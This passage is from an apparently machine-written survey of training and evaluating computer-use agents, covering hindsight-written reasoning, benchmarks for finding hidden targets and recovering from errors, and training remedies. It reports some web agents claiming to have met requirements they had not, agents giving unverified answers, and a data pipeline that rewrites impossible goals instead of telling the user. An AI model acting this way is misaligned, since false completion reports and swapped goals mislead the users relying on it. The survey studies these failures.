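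*IGG* (Kim, Son and Oh, 2026) is a benchmark that lets agents continue after a wrong click. The agent has eight actions to reveal and click a target in a working imitation of an application such as Gmail or Figma. The target may be further down the page, in a collapsed panel or under a movable note, and the instruction names it without explaining how to reveal it. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 79.4 percent of the 601 tasks, and the best open model on 31.6 percent. People succeeded in 94.6 percent of their attempts at a sample of 21 tasks.

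Kim and colleagues then helped Qwen3-VL in various ways to find out where it went wrong:

| Help given to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8% |
| The type of action that would reveal the target | 33.9% |
| A description of the whole procedure | 56.9% |
| The target already revealed | 81.9% |

The model could usually recognize the target once it appeared, but had trouble making the target appear. On tasks that called for dragging something out of the way, none of its 59 failed runs included a drag.

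Their training experiment is one of the few tests of what agents learn from demonstrations that go straight to the target. A model drafted each instruction and a route to a target chosen in advance, and people corrected and replayed the routes, so the demonstrators knew where the target was. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL never dragged anything on the held-out tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on these routes, with extra weight on rare actions, it dragged in seven of the eight tasks that required it and solved four. Reinforcement learning raised the number solved to five, and the two stages together raised the success rate on all 120 held-out tasks from 40.0 to 59.2 percent.

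So an agent can learn from direct paths to look beyond what is visible. But these tasks often give a clue to where the target is. For example, a task to find Kai in the direct message list gives the agent good reason to scroll that list. The agent learns to act on the clue, as it would learn to click on Data in programs that have a Data menu. The experiment had no version with failed attempts left in the demonstrations, and the models produced actions without thoughts, so it doesn't test the effect of retrofitted reasoning.

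### Changed layouts and blocked routes

Some models appear to remember positions. In *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), when the page was zoomed, models clicked on whatever occupied the target's old place. Further training on altered screens did not improve their performance. This is the clearest sign of apparent knowledge in any of these tests, but the task was to find a visible button from a description, a skill that models mostly learn from labeled screenshots. An agent could have this weakness whether the instructions and thoughts in its training data were written before or after the actions.

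The models that Kim and colleagues trained did better. On 127 tasks that remained valid at five screen sizes, the trained Qwen3-VL beat the untrained one by 11.1 to 17.3 points at every size. It had trained only on a desktop layout, but it solved 60.6 percent of these tasks on a tall, narrow screen like a phone's, compared with 59.8 percent on the desktop layout. Since 103 of the tasks were in its training data, this shows that the behavior still worked in a new layout, but not that it would work on new tasks.

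Other tests add disturbances such as pop-ups. *GUI-Robust* (2025) compared three general models with two specialized agents, and all five did much worse under abnormal conditions. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tested seven agents with 42 kinds of disturbance. Success fell, and the agents' trajectories changed substantially even when they completed the task. A changed trajectory can be a good sign, because an agent has to depart from its usual steps to get around an obstacle. A benchmark that compared every run with one reference path would count this detour as an error.

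*AgentHeal* (2026) blocks the main route to the information an agent needs, and reports that current web agents often loop or give answers they haven't verified. Unverified answers are the closest these tests come to the last sign in the first table, confidence that doesn't match accuracy. WorldGUI, *Chart the Invisible* and IGG don't ask agents how sure they are. Researchers could measure how well confidence matches accuracy fairly simply, by collecting every thought that states a location before the agent has seen it and counting how often the target is there.

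### Recovery from errors

An agent can leave a wrong menu with one click, but it has to undo some other mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could restore an earlier state of the computer. They replayed successful runs several times and kept those that succeeded every time. They then stopped a run partway, took wrong actions, and gave the agent up to ten steps to restore the state from before those actions. To check the result, they compared the screen with the earlier one and replayed the rest of the original run to see whether the task still succeeded.

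Without being told to go back, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rarely restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1 percent of the time on average. Telling the agents to go back and showing them the earlier screen raised recovery by an average of 17.86 points, with general models gaining much more than specialized ones. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on trajectories that only move toward completing a task "may weaken" the ability to recover.

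This suggestion is especially relevant to EvoCUA, because its initial training used retrofitted thoughts and a later stage masked redundant steps. But Xue and colleagues had a model write each instruction, along with a program for checking the result, before any agent attempted the task, so the instructions were not written in hindsight. They also trained the agent to reflect on its mistakes and plan how to recover. The poor result could therefore come from the retrofitted thoughts, the masking, a learned preference for continuing, or some other property of the model. Bang and colleagues did not test EvoCUA's base model, so their results do not show whether it had the ability before this training.

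An agent can also search well without restoring an old state. For example, it might open File, find no export command and then open Tools. EvoCUA completed about 55 percent of OSWorld tasks in the same study, so it must often complete tasks without going back.

One failure that Bang and colleagues describe is closer to the eight-menu problem. An agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman, and after an imperfect recovery a terminal window covered the screen. The agent scrolled down to look for the font as though the font list were still open. It acted on its record of the earlier steps even though the screenshot contradicted that record.

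Wrong turns are common enough that an agent's ability to recover from them matters. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) adds an explicit backtracking procedure to a computer-use agent. The procedure started in 35.8 percent of tasks and returned the agent to a valid state in 65.5 percent of those attempts, using an average of 2.72 steps. Because the recovery comes from the added procedure, these results don't show that the underlying model would backtrack without it.

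### Live websites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) shows the contrast between searching and committing to a guess most clearly. The researchers tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They started each agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google, because a simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result had solved 51 percent of a sample from the older WebVoyager benchmark.

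OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3 percent of the tasks, Claude 3.7 with computer use 56.3 percent, and the other four agents about 30 percent each. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person. It explored the site, checked the requirements again and corrected filters it had missed. Most of the others took about as many steps as a person when they succeeded, but tended to commit to one approach and get stuck. They also repeated actions, gave up early and claimed to have met requirements that they hadn't.

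Not all of Operator's extra steps were useful searching. It used nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, and repeated actions and pop-ups accounted for much of the increase. It also sometimes missed an obscure site feature that the task depended on. But its success shows that an agent can look inefficient compared with a direct path and still be more useful.

These results can't be attributed to hindsight writing, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their training trajectories, and SeeAct, one of the weaker agents, is a program that prompts a general model. With GPT-5, SeeAct later reached 42.3 percent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), up from 30.7 percent in the original study. The two studies graded their runs separately, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the choice of general model clearly matters a lot. All of these agents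 date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

Two projects that do train on tasks derived from exploration report good results in unfamiliar environments. *SynthAgent* (2025) refines both the tasks and the trajectories before training, and concludes from tests on WebArena and Online-Mind2Web that its agent generalizes across diverse websites. *OpenMobile* (2026) explores phone apps before writing instructions for them, and its agents also did well in environments absent from their training. NNetNav's agents, by contrast, did much worse on unfamiliar sites and often went round in loops.

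OpenMobile attributes its success both to the broad range of app functions in its training data and to the data's examples of recovering from errors. Its results therefore don't show that exploration-derived instructions would have been enough by themselves. Success in a new app also doesn't prove that an agent searched, because many apps put their settings in the same place.

### When knowing the location is enough

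Most people who ask an agent to export a file don't want it to search through eight menus. On a popular site that seldom changes, an agent that goes straight to the right page is faster, cheaper to run and less likely to click something harmful. Operator's thoroughness made it slow, and some of the difficult tasks took it up to 44 minutes. From this point of view, training on direct paths teaches agents to do what users want, and a benchmark that moves the target penalizes them for failing in a situation they may rarely meet.

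There is good evidence that knowing locations helps agents. In WorldGUI, removing the tutorial lowered the success rate of the researchers' own agent from 42.9 to 28.6 percent on a subset of the applications. *WebNavigator* (2026) gives its agent a map of each site. Only 12.4 percent of the agent's failures on WebArena came from choosing the wrong page or no page, while 58.7 percent happened after it had reached the right one.

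WebNavigator also weakens the case for putting this knowledge into training data, because when a site changes, a developer can update the map without retraining the model.

Reinforcement learning may be able to teach the search that demonstrations leave out, since an agent that stops after the wrong menu earns no reward. Qin and colleagues' results on Countdown number puzzles provide some support. After reinforcement learning, their model trained on search records solved nearly 70 percent of the puzzles, well above the 57 percent solved by the method it had learned from. It had moved away from that method and found better ways to search. The model trained on solutions improved too, to a little over 40 percent on its first answer, but its answers became so similar that extra attempts helped much less than before. It had mainly learned to solve on the first attempt the puzzles it could already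 solve in several.

Kim and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning improved their agent after fine-tuning that gave extra weight to rare actions such as dragging, but not after ordinary fine-tuning. An agent that never drags can't be rewarded for dragging. In the eight-menu program, reward can strengthen the habit of trying a second menu only if the agent sometimes tries one. Most language models probably do at first, but heavy fine-tuning on direct paths could make this rare.

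Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good search even then. *AHEAD* (2026) describes an agent trained this way in ALFWorld, the simulated household, that had to put a heated plate in a cabinet. It overlooked the plates in front of it and kept returning to the same countertops and empty cabinets until it reached the 50-step limit. The example was presented to show the advantages of a competing method, so it isn't evidence of how common such failures are.

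Imitation can also make an agent more thorough. *Agent-R²* (2026) trained a small model on 4,000 synthesized office tasks. Before training, the model tended to stop early, and in 55 percent of cases it wrote the final document immediately after an error it hadn't fixed. Supervised fine-tuning lengthened its exploration and lowered that figure to 16 percent, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 11 percent. The share of numerical errors it corrected rose from 60.7 to 79.6 and then 85.7 percent. Most of the improvement on both measures came from imitating data designed to show exploration and checking.

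## How can demonstrations be limited to what the agent could know?

Re-execution removes hindsight from the actions, but a developer who has paid for recordings of people can't have those people redo the tasks. Other methods keep the recordings and change what the writer of the thoughts sees, which mistakes stay in the data, or how training uses the outcome.

### Thoughts sampled before the action

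In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a family of computer-use models from ByteDance. They argue that when the writer of a thought already knows the action, the thought may match the action only by coincidence, without being the reasoning that would have led to it. For their training data, they first had a model write thoughts in the usual way, with the recorded action in view, and then added a second stage called thought bootstrapping.

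In this stage, an early version of UI-TARS receives the instruction, the history and the current screen, but not the recorded action. Several times, it writes a thought and then chooses an action. The pipeline keeps a thought only if the action that followed it matches the recorded one. The kept thoughts are therefore what an ideal writer of retrofitted thoughts would produce if the early model were the agent.

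The method also has the ideal writer's weakness. Suppose the person who recorded the eight-menu task knew the right menu, and the early model has to guess. On average, seven of every eight guesses are wrong, and the filter discards them along with any confident thoughts before them. The confident thoughts that survive are all correct because the filter used the answer to select them, even though the model wrote them without it.

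The filter also leaves some steps without a thought. If the model picks the recorded action with probability $p$, the chance of at least one match in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. When all options are equally likely, ten attempts give a 99.9 percent chance of a match with two buttons, 74 percent with eight menus, and 18 percent with fifty folders. Thoughts therefore become rare at the steps where the demonstrator relied on private knowledge. In *CoT-Factory*, forward sampling of this kind left 26 percent of steps without a thought.

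Leaving out a thought is better than including a false one, but if the action stays in the data, the learner still trains on a click it cannot justify. Developers could find such steps by checking where a model rarely chooses the recorded action, although this can also happen because the model is weak or chooses another good route. He et al. avoided the filter by training on Claude's own choices for each recorded screen. That removes the bias, but nobody carried out those choices to see whether they worked.

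UI-TARS-72B succeeded on 24.6 percent of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps, slightly more than Claude's 22.0 percent at the time. The score is weak evidence about bootstrapping, because the training data came to about 50 billion tokens and included six million tutorials, both kinds of thoughts, and recordings without thoughts. Bootstrapping's clearest drawback is the computation it requires, since every step needs several samples.

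### Expectations written without the next screen

In *InfiGUIAgent*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent to write down what it expects each action to do, then compare this expectation with the next screen. A larger model wrote the training examples of these expectations and comparisons for existing recordings. For each expectation, Liu and colleagues gave this model the current screen, the reasoning and the action, but deliberately withheld the next screen. If it had seen that screen, its expectations would have been perfect, and an agent trained on them might not have learned to cope with unexpected results.

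This produces examples of unexpected outcomes from a recording that contains no mistakes, with little extra work. If the model predicts a new page and a small panel opens instead, the next reflection has to account for the difference. OpenCUA takes a similar precaution with what the learner sees by using an earlier screenshot.

The precaution doesn't cover the plan, because the model had seen the recorded action when it wrote the plan. In the eight-menu program, the plan might be to open Tools, and the expectation might be that the export command will appear there. If the demonstrator knew where the command was, it always does appear there, so any surprises are about details of the interface and not the target's location.

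Liu and colleagues do use the next screen in a separate exercise, in which the agent learns to predict a description of it from the current screen and the action. This is a more honest use of the next screen, because the agent practises predicting it instead of reasoning as if it had already seen it. But if every recorded click opens the right menu, the agent learns that the command appears wherever it clicks, which is the same error as in the game with the prize and the frog.

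The 2-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 9 percent of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 7 percent for ShowUI, which is the same size, and 5 percent for the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. These comparisons don't test the effect of withholding the next screen.

### Wrong turns and recoveries

An error-free recording can't show what to do after a real mistake. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) creates mistakes from such recordings in two ways. It can change the instruction so that a correct action becomes wrong. The next screenshot already shows that action's consequences. This is hindsight relabeling in reverse, since the action fails to fulfil the new instruction. It can also keep the instruction and insert an invented wrong action that leaves the screen unchanged.

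In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that existing training data contain too many simple mistakes. They compared three training sets, including OpenCUA's human recordings and the data from *GUI-Reflection*, with failed runs by 12 agents. Most mistakes in the training data were visible immediately, while the agents more often misjudged their plan or progress. Some of the agents' misjudgments became apparent only several steps later.

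The RoTS method collects an agent's real mistakes. It runs each task several times and arranges the runs as a tree, in which runs that begin with the same steps share a branch. In successful runs, it finds the steps where the agent is most likely to go wrong and continues from there to produce new failures. In failed runs, it locates the error, restores the state at that point and has an agent try to recover. The agent isn't trained to produce steps that a model judges incorrect, but those steps stay in the history.

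Bu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 steps from different sources. In each of the last three rows, a tenth of the steps show the agent or person reflecting on a mistake:

| Training data | Success after an injected error | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps without reflection | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human steps with human reflection | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human steps with reflection from RoTS | 19.5% | 18.8% |
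| RoTS steps with reflection from RoTS | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Human reflections added 0.8 points on OSWorld, and reflections on agents' mistakes added 3.5. OpenCUA allowed its annotators to make mistakes, but these were apparently less useful for this purpose than the agents' mistakes. The two sets also differ in who wrote the thoughts, so the kind of mistake may not explain the whole difference.

When reflective steps made up 30 percent of the data, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8 percent, lower than with no reflective steps. Even the final models sometimes reflected when nothing was wrong and ran out of steps.

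The recoveries also contain hindsight. Before an agent tries to recover, a model reads other attempts at the same task and writes advice for the agent. If one of those attempts found the export command under Tools, the advice may be to look there. The training example includes the instruction, the history and the screen, but not the advice. The learner sees an agent leave the wrong menu and go straight to the right one, so it doesn't learn to keep searching when its second guess is also wrong. The advice still seems to help. Adding these recoveries to ordinary runs raised success after an error from 12.1 to 18.1 percent, while adding exploration without advice raised it to 14.4 percent.

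A live expert can keep demonstrations within what the agent could know. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the model being trained begins a software task and an expert model takes over partway through. The expert inherits the first model's mistakes and, if it has no extra information, has to search for a way to recover from them. But the expert must act in a working environment, so this method can't use old recordings.

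When UI-TARS made a mistake, human annotators gave the right action for that step and also showed what to do after the error. For example, if the agent closed a page instead of bookmarking it, the next step was to reopen the page. Qin and colleagues trained the model on the corrected steps, then trained it to prefer them to the originals. Like OpenCUA's reflector, an annotator who has seen the next screen may mark a sensible first guess as a mistake, and preference training would then discourage such guesses.

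Some pipelines rewrite the goal when a task proves impossible. In an example from *GUI-ReWalk* (2025), a search for a file in a local app becomes a web search. That completes the trajectory, but a user who wanted a file on their own computer would be better served by hearing that it isn't there.

An agent that recovers poorly from mistakes can do worse than one that doesn't try to recover. Bang and colleagues took tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and returned the computer to a state partway through the run. With only a few retries allowed, resuming from that state worked better than starting again. But when EvoCUA had to restore the earlier state itself, its OSWorld score fell from 54.9 to 51.6 percent, while the score of the general model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 38.8 to 41.6 percent. These changes are about as large as the variation between runs, so their direction is only suggestive.

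### Outcomes as scores

The outcome can also help training without appearing in any text the agent learns to write. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, use it to decide which actions deserve credit. An agent attempts a task several times, and after each run its own model calculates how likely each action was, both with and without the final observation:

$$u_t = \frac{p(a_t \mid h_t, \text{outcome})}{p(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

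A ratio above 1 means that the action looks more sensible once the outcome is known. The algorithm divides each ratio by the average for the run and limits extreme values, which gives a weight $\rho_t$. It then multiplies the discounted reward by this weight:

$$Q_t = \rho_t\, \gamma^{T-t} R$$

Finally, it compares these values among actions taken from the same observed state in different runs, and combines the result with a comparison of whole runs. The agent chose every action without knowing the outcome, and training updates the agent on each action in its original context.

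The earlier use of action likelihood favored false thoughts that made the recorded action seem certain. That can't happen here because nobody writes a new thought. Dividing by the original likelihood also prevents an action from getting extra credit just because the agent would probably have taken it anyway.

Hindsight can still make a sensible guess look bad. Suppose an agent opens File, finds nothing, and then opens Tools and finds the export command, having given each click a probability of 1/8. Given the final screen, the model might assign 1/32 to File and 3/4 to Tools. The ratios of the hindsight probabilities to the original ones are 0.25 and 6, or 0.08 and 1.92 after dividing by their average. Opening File gets almost no credit, although it was as good a guess as opening Tools. RELACE reduces this problem by removing negative step-level corrections from successful runs, so the agent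 isn't penalized for looking in File first.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE succeeded 96.35 percent of the time in ALFWorld, the simulated household, compared with 90.88 percent for GiGPO, a similar method that doesn't use the outcome in this way. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GiGPO reached 73.83 percent, weighting only by the likelihood with hindsight reached 75.78 percent, and using the full ratio reached 79.43 percent. The ALFWorld result is stronger evidence because published WebShop scores vary by two or three points between runs.

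The weights have no effect on a run with zero reward, because they multiply the reward. They also measure only what Chakrabarti and Indurthi call retrospective relevance, which does not prove that an action caused the outcome.

### Hindsight as a teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes an answer, and a copy that is given a solution assigns probabilities to the next word at each point in that answer. The first model learns to match those probabilities, so it gets guidance on its own attempts instead of a polished demonstration to imitate.

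Two papers from November 2026 raise doubts about how much the solution contributes. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the copy a larger model's reasoning on mathematical problems. Whether that reasoning ended in the correct answer made little difference, whereas in supervised fine-tuning, incorrect reasoning produced much weaker students. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that a copy allowed to think at length could improve a model that answered without thinking, even when the copy was not given the solution. For someone building an agent, these results are reassuring about the risks of hindsight, but they are also a reason not to assume that hindsight causes the gains.

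Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, use hindsight to improve predictions made before acting. The model first predicts which pitfalls a task may hold or what knowledge it will need. After the run, a copy of the model reads the whole record and the correct answer, and rates the words of that prediction. If $x$ is the task, $e$ the environment, $\tau$ the completed run and $z$ the prediction, training reduces the difference

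$$D\big(p(z \mid x, e, \tau)\;\|\;p(z \mid x, e)\big)$$

The agent doesn't have to write such predictions when it is used. Training on them changes the same model that chooses the actions.

In the eight-menu program, this works better for some lessons than for others. With hindsight, the copy might favor "The export command is under Tools" in one program and "The export command is under File" in another. Averaging over programs would teach the model to name a menu at random while still sounding certain. But "The command may not be in the first menu you open" is useful in almost every program, and the model can learn it without knowing where the command is.

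The results partly agree. During training, the difference between predictions with and without hindsight fell by 30 to 47 percent for pitfalls but hardly changed for knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues added pitfall predictions to ordinary reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 67.75 to 71.00 percent on ALFWorld and from 77.21 to 83.13 on WebShop. Adding knowledge as well raised the ALFWorld score to 75.38 percent, but with another training method, adding knowledge lowered the score from 68.50 to 55.87 percent.

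The averages also hide large differences between task types. None of the eight variants tested in ALFWorld improved on all six types, and the change on tasks that involved looking at an object ranged from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 40. Having the agent write its predictions before acting clearly helped in only one of four cases. One prediction mistook a limit on how much the agent could carry for a limit on how much the destination could hold. An agent that reads such a mistake at the start may follow it for the whole run.

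In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, Simon, Eble and Radons (2026) propose learning whole plans from known solutions. A model would turn a mathematical proof into a detailed plan and then into a brief idea. The same model would learn to predict the idea and the plan from the problem alone, and to follow them. In their prompts, the researchers warn the model against hindsight bias and ask for ideas that someone could plausibly have had at the start. The October 2026 proposal has no experiments yet.

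It does include a test beyond the prompts. The model tries to solve the problem several times with a proposed plan but without the original proof, and training keeps the plans that work best. This is a sensible way to test whether an idea is useful for a proof. For an agent searching through menus, however, the highest score would go to a plan that named the right menu. Testing whether someone could have thought of the plan would also require measuring how likely the model was to propose it before seeing the solution.

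### Practice and reward

Kim and colleagues' experiment with dragging suggested that reward can't strengthen an action the agent never takes. This limits reinforcement learning, which seems to offer a simpler solution. How strict the limit is depends on how training compares the agent's attempts.

Many current methods have the agent attempt each task several times and compare the results. In its basic form, the learning signal for attempt $i$ is

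$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the signal is zero. In the earlier example, the export command is under Tools in 90 percent of programs. An agent that never looks anywhere else succeeds on every attempt in those programs and fails on every attempt in the rest. It learns nothing from either group, so its success rate stays at 90 percent however long the training lasts.

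If the agent tries other menus in just 1 percent of its attempts, and always finds the command when it does, about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts in the difficult programs will include a success. A single success in a group of eight gets a strong positive signal of about 2.6, so the habit of searching can grow quickly once it appears. This is a reason to leave some wrong turns in the initial data, even if they make the demonstrations look clumsy.

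Zhang and colleagues trained models of four sizes on programming tasks and found that 37 to 98 percent of groups provided no signal because every attempt received the same reward. The weakest model failed nearly everything, while the strongest had more groups where every attempt succeeded than groups where every attempt failed. With reinforcement learning alone, the 2-billion-parameter model ended with a training success rate of 0 percent. Adding self-retrospection raised this to 60.6 percent with the same number of attempts. This shows that failed runs can be useful, but the copy that rated the predictions also had access to correct answers, which reward alone doesn't supply.

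Reward is even less likely to correct what the agent writes. In the basic method, every word in a successful run gets the same positive signal. If the agent writes "The export command is under Tools", finds that it isn't, and then completes the task after finding it under File, training reinforces both the false statement and the recovery. The agent could become good at searching while still writing as if it knew the answer. Fixing this would require rewarding accurate statements as well as completed tasks.

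So reinforcement learning mostly builds on what the agent has learned by imitation, as it did in the Countdown puzzles. No experiment has yet trained two matching web agents, one on hindsight data and the other on forward data, and then given both the same reinforcement learning.

| Remedy | Information gap it closes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the thought before the action | The writer doesn't know the recorded action | The filter keeps only guesses that match it |
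| Withhold the next screen | The writer doesn't know what the action will reveal | The plan still depends on the recorded action |
| Add the agent's own mistakes and recoveries | The demonstrations include situations the agent gets itself into | Advice or corrections may depend on the outcome |
| Use the outcome to score actions | No hindsight enters the agent's context or its text | Sensible wrong guesses may get too little credit |
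| Use the outcome to teach predictions | The agent learns what it could have anticipated | It may state unpredictable facts with confidence |
| Test plans without the original solution | The solver can't copy the solution directly | The plan may give away the answer |
| Let the agent practise for reward | Actions depend only on what the agent has seen | Reward can't reinforce a search the agent never tries |
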